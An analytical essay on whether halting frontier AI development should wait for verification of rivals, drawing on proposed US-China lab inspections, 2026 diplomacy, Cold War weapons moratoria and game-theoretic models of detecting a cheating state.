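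A rival may gain less from hidden research than this suggests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and several of the most important advances depend on scale. A secret team could collect promising ideas, but it would need many more chips to learn which ones work at scale, and using those chips would make the team easier to detect.

Scher also guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law even when they might get away with breaking it. That estimate is reassuring about companies and academics, but a state running a secret project would not prosecute the people working on it. As AI systems take over more of the research, such a project will also need fewer people who might reveal it.

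Smaller training runs become more of a problem as methods improve. The parties could keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

A state could bypass limits on training by stealing a copy of a foreign model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. Better security in the leading country's own laboratories would do more to prevent this than inspectors abroad.

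### Would auditors be enough today?

Anthropic considers a training run harder to detect than a missile silo, but Choussat and Khoja think the United States and China could verify a slowdown now. Under their proposal, each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. Choussat and Khoja say much of the monitoring system already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes.

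The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether the rival consents to inspection. The comparison with silos makes most sense as a claim about what a country can see from outside, with little or no help from its rival. Choussat and Khoja assume that both governments have agreed to open their companies to each other. They expect such an agreement to become possible after a political shock, such as mass unemployment or terrorists using AI to make weapons, because each government would then want to know that the other was being careful. Believing that detection is very hard today is compatible with believing that inspectors with full access could detect a rival's AI development.

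Anthropic does not seem to think verification is hopeless. The Center for American Progress quotes a later statement in which the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

Even with consent, auditors inside the main companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja recognise this, and rely on chip records to rule out a large one. Their plan therefore needs a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips, including those made in Chinese factories and those sold years before the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that locating existing chips would take intelligence agencies and domestic police, as well as compulsory reporting and surprise inspections. Auditors would probably be good at catching a company that broke the rules against its government's wishes, but would be much less reliable against a government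 that was cheating.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a government refused inspectors or later expelled them, the other country could slow its rival by restricting exports, sabotaging suppliers or attacking training runs. None of this would verify anything, and the sabotage could cause the kind of conflict that they want a slowdown to prevent.

### The danger of showing too much

A government may refuse inspectors even if it intends to keep its promises. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). The information about its weapons that a state must reveal to prove it is complying with a limit may also help its rival attack or overtake it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no such level exists, and the two sides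 keep arming although both would be better off with a limit.

AI has a version of this problem, because an inspector who reads a laboratory's code could take its methods home, and one who visits its data centres would learn where to aim an attack. Losing methods would hurt the leader more, because it has more worth copying. In Gan's terms, inspections would increase diffusion, and the follower would need less time to catch up if the agreement collapsed.

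Choussat and Khoja, like the AI Futures Project, think AI companies have poor security, and they conclude that inspections would not expose many more secrets than the companies already lose. Employees already move between companies, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign state could bribe or coerce some of them.

If secrets leak as easily as Choussat and Khoja's examples suggest, the American lead is worth less than opponents of a halt believe, and a halt would put less at risk. Spies who can copy a laboratory's methods can presumably also find out whether it is training a new model, so detection should be easier than Anthropic suggests. However, most of Choussat and Khoja's examples concern American laboratories, and China might be able to learn much more about those than the United States can learn about Chinese ones.

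How much a country has to reveal also depends on the rule inspectors are enforcing. They can count chips or check for slow connections without reading any code, but they would have to read a lot of it to tell forbidden research from permitted research. So a simple ban on large training runs may be easier to verify safely than a carefully drawn slowdown, even though it would block more useful work. Verifying the ban could still reveal where the data centres are.

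### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are a long way from exchanging inspectors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held the first session of a new AI dialogue. The next day the White House announced that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council issued almost the same text a day later but used the term "AI". Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions limits on development or ways to verify them.

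An incident channel carries only what the other government chooses to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing good practice would help each side understand the other's methods but would not let either test the other's unreleased models.

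Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump announced the next day that they would also set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI but contained no major breakthrough. At the start of December, with another meeting due that month in Miami, the two countries had announced no verifiable limit on frontier development.

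MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping the talks modest, with the two sides exchanging technical practices but not negotiating anything like an arms-control deal. More ambitious talks would also raise the question of who could do the inspecting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that, in both countries, expertise in testing models and the authority to use it often belong to separate bodies.

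Outside audits are a recent idea even in the United States. On 3 December six American companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Admitting auditors who work for the Chinese government would be a much bigger step.

Congress has begun to consider verification. The Star reported in May that a draft House spending bill included an initiative to develop "verification approaches for potential international agreements". In September Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley proposed a bill on talks with China. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate safeguards, including ways to verify compliance, and remove legal barriers to narrowly defined discussions between the two countries' experts, according to IANS's *US bill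 seeks AI safety pact with China*. It would also give $100 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which would develop common standards for testing and verification. Liccardo argues that much of the technical work has to start before political leaders can negotiate usefully. He is probably right, since most of the methods still need years of development.

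The bill would forbid participants to share proprietary technology, information that could help with distillation, or sensitive security information. Experts could still work out together how to count chips or limit the connections between chips. But the inspections that Choussat and Khoja propose would reveal to Chinese officials much of the information that the bill forbids American experts to share.

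## What happened when states stopped weapons work without being able to check their rivals?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union several times stopped weapons work or withdrew weapons without any way to inspect what the other side was doing. The results ranged from huge secret cheating to the fastest cuts ever made to the American nuclear arsenal. Four cases are well documented, and the oldest still shaped American thinking 25 years later.

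### The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defences such as immunisation. No agreement required this. Nixon hoped that other nations would follow, but he did not make the decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. American intelligence suspected that the Soviets had a programme but knew little about it.

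The decision followed a review by the National Security Council. The Defense Secretary had recommended the review partly because he expected public criticism, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Nixon's scientific advisers thought that pathogens acted slowly, behaved unpredictably and stored poorly, as Bidgood and Revill (2026) report in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The council judged that biological weapons had little value for retaliation, and the United States kept its chemical weapons.

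Secret American trials had shown that the biological weapons Nixon gave up could kill on a mass scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, so the common claim that they were useless is only partly true. The article calls it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. A country that already had a nuclear arsenal gained little from a second means of mass killing and stood to lose if the technology spread.

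The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it publicly moved towards the American position and agreed to a separate ban on biological ones. The resulting convention, signed in 1972, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and in 1979 anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the work was far too large to be defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

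The United States tried hard to prove that its halt was real. It destroyed its stocks with wide press coverage, converted its facilities to other uses and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. A leading Russian expert on America later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did.

Supporters of a verifiability standard can fairly cite this case, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and broke it for 20 years. But the American halt did not rely on Soviet honesty, because the United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. There is also no sign that the Soviet programme ever gave Moscow an advantage it could use. If Nixon had waited for verification, both superpowers would probably have been producing lethal pathogens through the 1970s. The convention did more harm than the halt in one respect, because it gave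 other countries a false assurance that the Soviet Union had stopped too.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular, and each government hoped to gain from a treaty, or at least from seeming to want one.

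Foreign monitoring stations could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but might miss small underground ones. Preparations to resume testing were even harder to detect. Both sides continued to design weapons during the moratorium.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion ever, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In the official American record, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville, an intelligence official, told colleagues that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had obviously continued its design work since 1958. At the same meeting, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it most worrying that even a treaty would not prevent such preparations.

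The Soviet Union wanted to test, and so did many Americans. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the United States could test small battlefield weapons. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans favoured testing by two to one.

It is less clear how much the United States lost by keeping to the moratorium. Time's *The Atom* claimed that the country had been penalised while the Russians prepared, and reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 that scientists were anxious to test fully. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. The atmospheric operation needed 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, and Time quoted the operation's scientific director as saying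 that such preparations normally took two years.

So the United States lost readiness more than knowledge. An eight-month delay still left it with many times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. In return, only France tested nuclear weapons for almost three years. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, counts the testing moratorium as a partial success that then failed.

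Kennedy concluded that any new agreement should include inspection for test preparations as well as for tests, as Time reported in early 1962. He also refused to accept another indefinite moratorium. But in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) combined that refusal with a pause in underground tests during talks, while keeping the country ready to resume at any time. The treaty that followed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect.

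### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He first promised a halt until the end of the year, then extended it several times. The United States tested openly throughout, so the Soviet Union knew its rival had not stopped.

Gorbachev said he wanted to break a "vicious circle" and revive the stalled arms talks. His motives were probably mixed, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons.

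President Ronald Reagan thought the Soviet Union had finished its own tests and was asking the United States to stop before catching up. Some of his officials also remembered 1961 and, in the words of Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, were determined "never to be taken in again". The administration cited the difficulty of verifying a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

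Verification may not have been the main obstacle, though. By December 1986 the Soviet government was offering on-site inspections and international checks, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, but the United States still refused to stop testing. Reagan had concluded a year earlier that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that even perfect inspections would not have answered. His spokesman similarly said in public that these weapons remained an important part of the American deterrent (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*).

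The halt became harder to defend in Moscow as American testing continued. FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored Soviet media, noted in August that Gorbachev had acknowledged "justified" alarm among Soviet citizens about the risk. In December five senior officials, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the country resume testing after the first American test of 1987. In their secret paper, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1986), they counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and judged that the halt had been politically valuable but that extending it might harm Soviet security. The United States tested in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

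That paper is good evidence of how much harm the halt in testing did, because it was not written for the public and there was every reason to mention any damage already done. It contains only a warning that damage might come. A country with thousands of tested warheads could go 19 months without a new test and still deter an attack.

The gains are harder to measure. American and Soviet experts began meeting on nuclear testing in July 1986, and the two countries ran a joint verification experiment in 1988. In 1990 they ratified two old treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. But Reagan had proposed visits to test sites as early as 1984, so some of this might have happened without the moratorium.

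### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do much the same, but was prepared to go ahead whatever it did.

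Bush had good relations with Gorbachev but worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. A month earlier, plotters had detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and the country was beginning to break up. If the Soviet Union responded by moving its weapons into central storage, both countries would be safer. Bush also wanted to save money, and many of the weapons had lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact ended. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was less enthusiastic because he thought some of the weapons reassured America's allies.

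Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Some of his officials doubted the American offer was genuine. The expected savings, about 11 billion roubles by one Soviet estimate, may have helped persuade them. Sokov and Potter say that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's. The National Security Archive (2016) adds that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years before, so Bush already had some idea of what Moscow would accept.

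The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, as Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. But neither Washington nor Moscow could fully check what the other had done. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes their promises as politically binding and impossible to verify, and Russia did not take up everything Bush had suggested. The United States was also cautious. Sokov and Potter report that it stored many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles and only decided to retire them in 2010.

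The new Soviet halt to testing also succeeded where the 1985 halt had failed. It encouraged members of Congress from both parties to propose an American moratorium, which became law in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to it ever since.

### Osgood's theory of small steps

Bush's announcement resembled a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out in a 1962 book and called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state that wants to reverse an arms race announces a conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond, but does not insist on a particular response. The state can take a bigger risk next time if the rival reciprocates, and can stop or reverse course if the rival takes advantage.

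The Belfer Center explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it. He also wanted the steps to vary in kind and the country to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. The strategy doesn't require verification or initial trust, because the first steps are safe even if the rival cheats.

The best evidence for the theory may be Kennedy's diplomacy in 1963. He knew Osgood's work, and in June he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The partial test ban followed less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments the previous autumn, and negotiations were already under way, so the announcement does not fully explain the treaty.

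The 1985 and 1991 cases fit the theory less well. Gorbachev's test moratorium was limited and easy to reverse, as Osgood recommended. Gorbachev kept it up despite repeated refusals, but it did not stop any American tests. Bush's cuts were far larger than the first steps Osgood had in mind, and they succeeded within days, when relations were already good.

How each leader presented his offer may have mattered. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* describes the state taking an initiative as trying to manage impressions, and the state receiving it as having to work out what it means. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before publicly announcing his moratorium, and American officials took it for a publicity stunt. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television.

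Making a step safer can also make it less convincing. Osgood wanted steps that a state could reverse. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose steps that are costly and difficult to reverse, because a rival can dismiss anything else as empty talk. A halt on training frontier models would be expensive, but fairly easy to reverse as long as the chips and researchers were still there. Being able to resume training would protect the country that halted, but it would also give China a reason to doubt that the halt would last.

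A state that makes a real sacrifice cannot be sure its rival will respond either. The Soviet military kept making biological weapons after the United States had destroyed its own. Studies of whether states match each other's arms policies have found only weak evidence that they do. A government would be unwise to order a halt only because its rival might follow.

### Does frontier AI resemble these weapons?

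Each of the Cold War halts has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Halt | What the halting state kept | Closest kind of AI halt | Could it see its rival continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear and chemical weapons, defensive research | Research, with safety work exempt | Hardly at all |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Its arsenal and its design work | Training | Large tests, but not preparations |
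| Nuclear tests, 1985–1987 | Its arsenal and its design work | Training | Yes, the rival continued openly |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Its long-range weapons and some stored warheads | Deployment | Only in part |

Frontier AI most resembles these weapons in the danger it poses to the country developing it. Fallout from American tests landed on Americans, and Nixon said that biological warfare could have uncontrollable consequences. Stopping reduced these dangers at home regardless of what the Soviet Union did. A halt that prevented an American laboratory from losing control of its models would also reduce the danger at home, but a similar accident in China could still reach the United States.

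A nuclear deterrent made all four halts much safer, because Moscow could not have attacked without fear of retaliation, however much it cheated on biological weapons. An American halt on AI would leave the same deterrent in place. Opponents of a halt can reply that very advanced AI might one day undermine it, for example by finding submarines or disabling command systems. Nobody has shown that it can, and a rival would need time to turn a better model into a working weapon. The deterrent therefore protects a country well during a halt of a few months, but its protection is less certain over many years. It does not prevent a loss of markets or influence.

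The comparison is weakest on economic cost. Nobody outside the armed forces needed anthrax bombs or nuclear artillery shells, and giving them up saved money. Frontier models are commercial products that help with medicine, software and science as well as weapons. A training halt would leave existing models in use, much as a test moratorium left existing warheads in service, but the country would still lose whatever the next models could have done, and none of the four halts involved a comparable sacrifice.

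The four cases provide little evidence about what happens when a state gives up something it badly needs, because the governments chose to stop work they could do without. Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from so few examples, all of them American or Soviet.

Unilateral steps also seem to work better once weapons development has reached a plateau. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces by 1991, but in 1985 the United States was still modernising its own. AI is nowhere near a plateau, and China is behind. If the United States stopped and asked China to do the same, China could complain, as Reagan did in 1985, that its rival wanted to stop just when it was ahead.

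Timing may be the most serious difference. In 1961 the first Soviet explosion made it obvious that the moratorium was over, and the United States could safely take almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests because its arsenal was so large. A training run produces no such obvious signal, and a delay of eight months could use up most or all of the American lead in AI. Restarting a training run should be much quicker than assembling 40 ships in the Pacific, but only if the developer has kept its chips, staff and plans ready.

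## Does the demand for verification rule out every halt in principle?

Whether the verifiability standard forbids every halt depends on how much verification it requires. American officials argued for decades about how closely they had to be able to check nuclear treaties, and their arguments suggest three versions of the standard. A strict standard requires certainty that no rival is advancing. An effective standard requires that a government be able to detect a rival's advance in time to respond. A deterrent standard requires only that a rival expect to do better by keeping to the limit than by cheating.

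People who demand verification before a halt on frontier AI rarely say whether they mean certainty or something less. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, comes close to demanding certainty in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it. He also argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting, which implies that only certainty could sustain it.

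### Certainty that no rival is advancing

Finding a secret AI project proves that it exists, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that there isn't one. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 20% chance that China is secretly training a frontier model, and each round of inspections has an even chance of finding the project if it exists. After n rounds that find nothing, the chance that there is a project is

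0.2 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8).

That is 11% after one round, 0.8% after five and 0.02% after ten, but it never reaches zero. The example also favors the inspectors, because it gives them a fresh chance in every round. A project in a building they have never heard of would probably escape the tenth round for the same reason it escaped the first. Even a perfect search would not show what the rival would do next month.

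A treaty does not solve this problem. No treaty is completely verifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said in December 1987 that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden a missile somewhere. He was speaking a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, and his speech is preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Only a right to inspect any place at any time, without refusal, would offer even the hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its own territory.

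The strict standard therefore forbids every halt, from a two-week halt on deployment to a treaty that put inspectors in every known data centre. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on arms control warns that arguments about verification "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all". Some opponents of an AI halt may likewise object to the halt itself, while others may not have decided how much proof they need. One way to tell them apart is to ask what system of inspection they would accept.

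### Detection in time to respond

In his speech, Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond", which is a lower standard than certainty. He thought the INF Treaty met this standard even if the Soviet Union kept some missiles hidden, because turning them into a usable force would require testing them, training troops to use them and maintaining their bases, none of which it could do without being seen.

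His reasoning applies only partly to AI. A small secret research team resembles a hidden missile, since it can do little without many more chips. But a finished model needs no test flights or bases, so if a secret training run succeeded, the rival could start using the result immediately.

American officials were already using Nitze's definition in the 1970s, when they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect significant violations in time to offset them. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Reagan administration thought this too weak, because the Soviet Union might also break a treaty in ways that made no military difference but did political harm. The administration therefore adopted a standard that covered those violations too, and called it "effective" verification. But the two standards turned out to be much the same when officials defended treaties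 before the Senate.

The 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, shows how much uncertainty the standard of effective verification allows. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), American intelligence could count missiles in silos with virtual certainty. But its ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage was "questionable", and it could rule out only a large programme to hide several hundred missiles or more. Without inspections, it also could not reliably tell how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The administration still judged the treaty as a whole effectively verifiable.

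One reason was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the likely forms of cheating would make little military difference, although they declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. A government that halted frontier AI would also have to decide how much secret progress it could tolerate. The other reason was that American officials thought Russia, after the Soviet collapse, had neither the means nor the motive for sophisticated cheating. The committee accepted this but added that gaps in monitoring would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The United States does not have such confidence in China today, so START is a poor argument for accepting equally large gaps in an AI agreement.

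Gan turns "in time to respond" into a calculation. Let D be the number of months a leader needs to detect a rival's advance, ℓ the number it needs to restart, and R the number left before the halt is due to end. The leader will still be ahead when it restarts if

min(D + ℓ, R) < T,

where T is the rival's catch-up time, counted from the month it begins to advance. The formula uses the smaller of D + ℓ and R because the leader restarts either when it has responded to an alarm or when the halt expires, whichever comes first.

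Suppose detecting a rival's advance takes six months and restarting takes two, though nobody has measured either. If the rival needs 12 months to catch up, the leader resumes work after eight, four months before the rival would have caught up. The leader doesn't need the rival's consent, provided its intelligence agencies can detect the advance in six months without it. But most of the lead would be gone. In the simple example with a gap of 29 points, only about five would be left after eight months, and the leader would have to return to full speed to rebuild the rest.

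A rival that continues openly makes the test easier to pass, because detection takes no time. The leader could then wait almost ten months before starting the two-month restart. A halt scheduled in advance to end before the rival could catch up would pass even if the government detected nothing.

The test is harder to pass if both countries stop for a long time and one later resumes in secret. After two years, growing computing power would have cut the catch-up time to 5.74 months, so a leader that needs eight months to detect the rival and restart would be more than two months too late.

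| Months both have paused when the rival secretly resumes | Catch-up time | Longest detection time that leaves two months to restart | Is six months fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 10 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 8.3 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.1 months | No |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.7 months | No |

A long agreement would therefore need a detection deadline that tightened over time, or an earlier end date. The result also depends on the size of the lead and diffusion. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that relies less on diffusion can catch up in 7.6 months, so a leader that needs eight months to respond would fail the test from the first day.

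Detecting a rival's advance is useless if the government does nothing about it. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms treaties because they believed the United States would lack the weapons or the political will to answer a Soviet violation. Political will may be less of a problem with AI, because AI companies would probably be eager to restart, whereas answering a missile violation meant persuading Congress to pay for new missiles. But if the government had halted training because it was dangerous, restarting would bring back the same danger.

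### Making cheating unprofitable

Gan also models a pause that both countries have agreed to, and asks how much monitoring would keep them from breaking it. Each government can pause or secretly advance. He gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. He subtracts 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, for example, each country gets (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table shows what one country gets in each case.

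| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart. The cheater then gets 1.0, as in an open race, instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of catching the cheater in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Pausing is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. The threshold is this low because, compared with pausing, a successful cheater gains only 0.7, while one that is caught loses 1.5.

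At that level of monitoring, a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might cheat because it valued winning more than Gan assumes. If success were worth 5 instead of 3.2, and nothing else changed, deterring it would take a 63% chance of detection. Part of a government might also cheat without its leaders' approval. In 1992, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that Russia's military might be able to keep breaking an agreement against civilian leaders' wishes, as its biological weapons programme suggested.

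More monitoring would reduce this danger, but it costs money. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings it would produce each month against a cheater, and each country pays 27 times that number. At the start of the pause, when the response window is 12 months, a 32% chance of timely detection requires 0.032 findings a month and costs each country 0.86. Both are willing to pay this because pausing together is worth 1.5 more to them than racing. Raising the chance of timely detection to 90% would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to them. They would pay for at most a 49% chance. In this example, a government that insisted on a high probability of detection would have to give up an agreement that could deter its rival with a lower one.

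Deterrence costs more as growing computing power shortens the response window, because monitors must find a cheater sooner. The cost reaches 1.46 by month 18 and 1.80 by month 24. After month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months, the cost exceeds the agreement's value of 1.5, and both countries would rather race. If restarting takes two months, this happens after month 10.9 instead. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

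Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. His deterrence argument also requires the threat to restart to be credible. It is credible in his example, where a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. But people who think racing is almost suicidal will find it hard to threaten a race. When Gan uses the risks from his own simulations, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

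Arms-control specialists have long disagreed about whether monitoring deters cheating. Krass concluded in SIPRI's *Verification* that it deters secret violations large enough to matter militarily, but does not stop a state from stretching a limit slightly or exploiting an ambiguous clause. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) argued instead that Soviet violations had not been deterred and were often militarily significant. One of its main examples was the SS-25 missile, which it considered a breach of the SALT II treaty.

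Some U.S. administrations have relied on deterrence with little or no monitoring because they thought a rival would gain nothing by cheating. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the 2002 Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. The Washington Times (2010) reported a State Department finding that Russia would gain questionable benefits by cheating on New START, the next nuclear treaty. A senior Republican senator asked why the United States should spend time and money negotiating a treaty that it expected Russia to violate.

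The same reasoning is harder to apply to a unilateral halt, because a rival that has promised nothing cannot cheat. The leader could still announce that it would halt training only while its rival also held back. With Gan's values, a rival that openly continued would get 1.0, because the leader would restart, instead of the 2.5 it could have had by stopping. But this result depends on the rival preferring a joint halt to a race. A Chinese government that expected to win the race, or thought American warnings about catastrophe were exaggerated, might prefer to race.

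### If both countries apply the standard

One objection to the verifiability standard is that if the United States and China both applied it, both would keep racing. Neither would halt until it had verified that the other had halted, and each could truthfully point out that the other was still training new models.

Supporters can reply that neither country has to go first. The two governments could agree on inspections and then stop on the same day, much as the INF Treaty required each side to let the other watch it destroy its missiles. This approach can lead to an agreement under the effective and deterrent standards, although Gan finds that both countries could still race after accepting monitoring. The strict standard would permanently prevent an agreement, since no inspection could satisfy it.

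This is a good defence of waiting for a treaty, but it does not help a country that wants to halt alone, and it assumes that the two countries need equal protection. A leader whose rival needs 12 months to catch up can stop first and still pass the effective test. A follower has no lead to use up, so it has more reason to wait, and it can check whether the leader's halt is real before deciding whether to join. Both governments could therefore apply the effective test without deadlock, provided that the leader did not demand the same assurance as the follower.

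The rival is not always to blame for a lack of verification. During the START talks, the United States pressed to monitor Soviet factories that made rocket motors, then dropped the demand in return for concessions on American bombers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence notes that this reduced the United States' ability to find hidden missiles. If the United States refused to let Chinese inspectors into its AI laboratories, it could not reasonably treat the resulting lack of inspections as proof that only China was preventing a halt.

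### Waiting for verification that does not exist yet

The standard may also be circular. Inspectors can enter a rival's data centres only if the rival consents, and it has little reason to consent while everyone is racing. If inspections require trust, and trust requires restraint, then a country that waits for inspections before showing restraint will wait forever. The history of START provides some support for this argument. The Senate committee wrote that START required openness that had been almost unimaginable in the 1980s, and attributed the treaty's terms to the fall in hostility during Gorbachev's last years in power.

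The INF Treaty is a strong counterexample to the claim that a country must halt before it can get verification. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles while trying to negotiate limits on both sides, and by 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to let American inspectors count its missiles, watch their destruction and monitor a factory. Governments can also pay for research into verification while their companies continue to train models, so requiring verification before a halt is not logically circular.

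Verification may take too long to arrange, however. The INF negotiations lasted six years and START took nine. If models became dangerous after two years and inspectors were ready only after six, a standard that requires verification would forbid a halt during the four years when it was most needed. A government that insists on verification should therefore be able to explain what it would do if the danger arrived first. It might reasonably accept detection by its own intelligence agencies in the meantime, but that is a weaker standard than the one it started with.

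### Withdrawing one dangerous model

Taken literally, the verifiability standard would forbid a government from withdrawing even one dangerous model until its rivals had withdrawn theirs. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive would have been unjustified for that reason alone. Even Anthropic, which protested the directive, did not argue that the government should first have verified a similar withdrawal in China.

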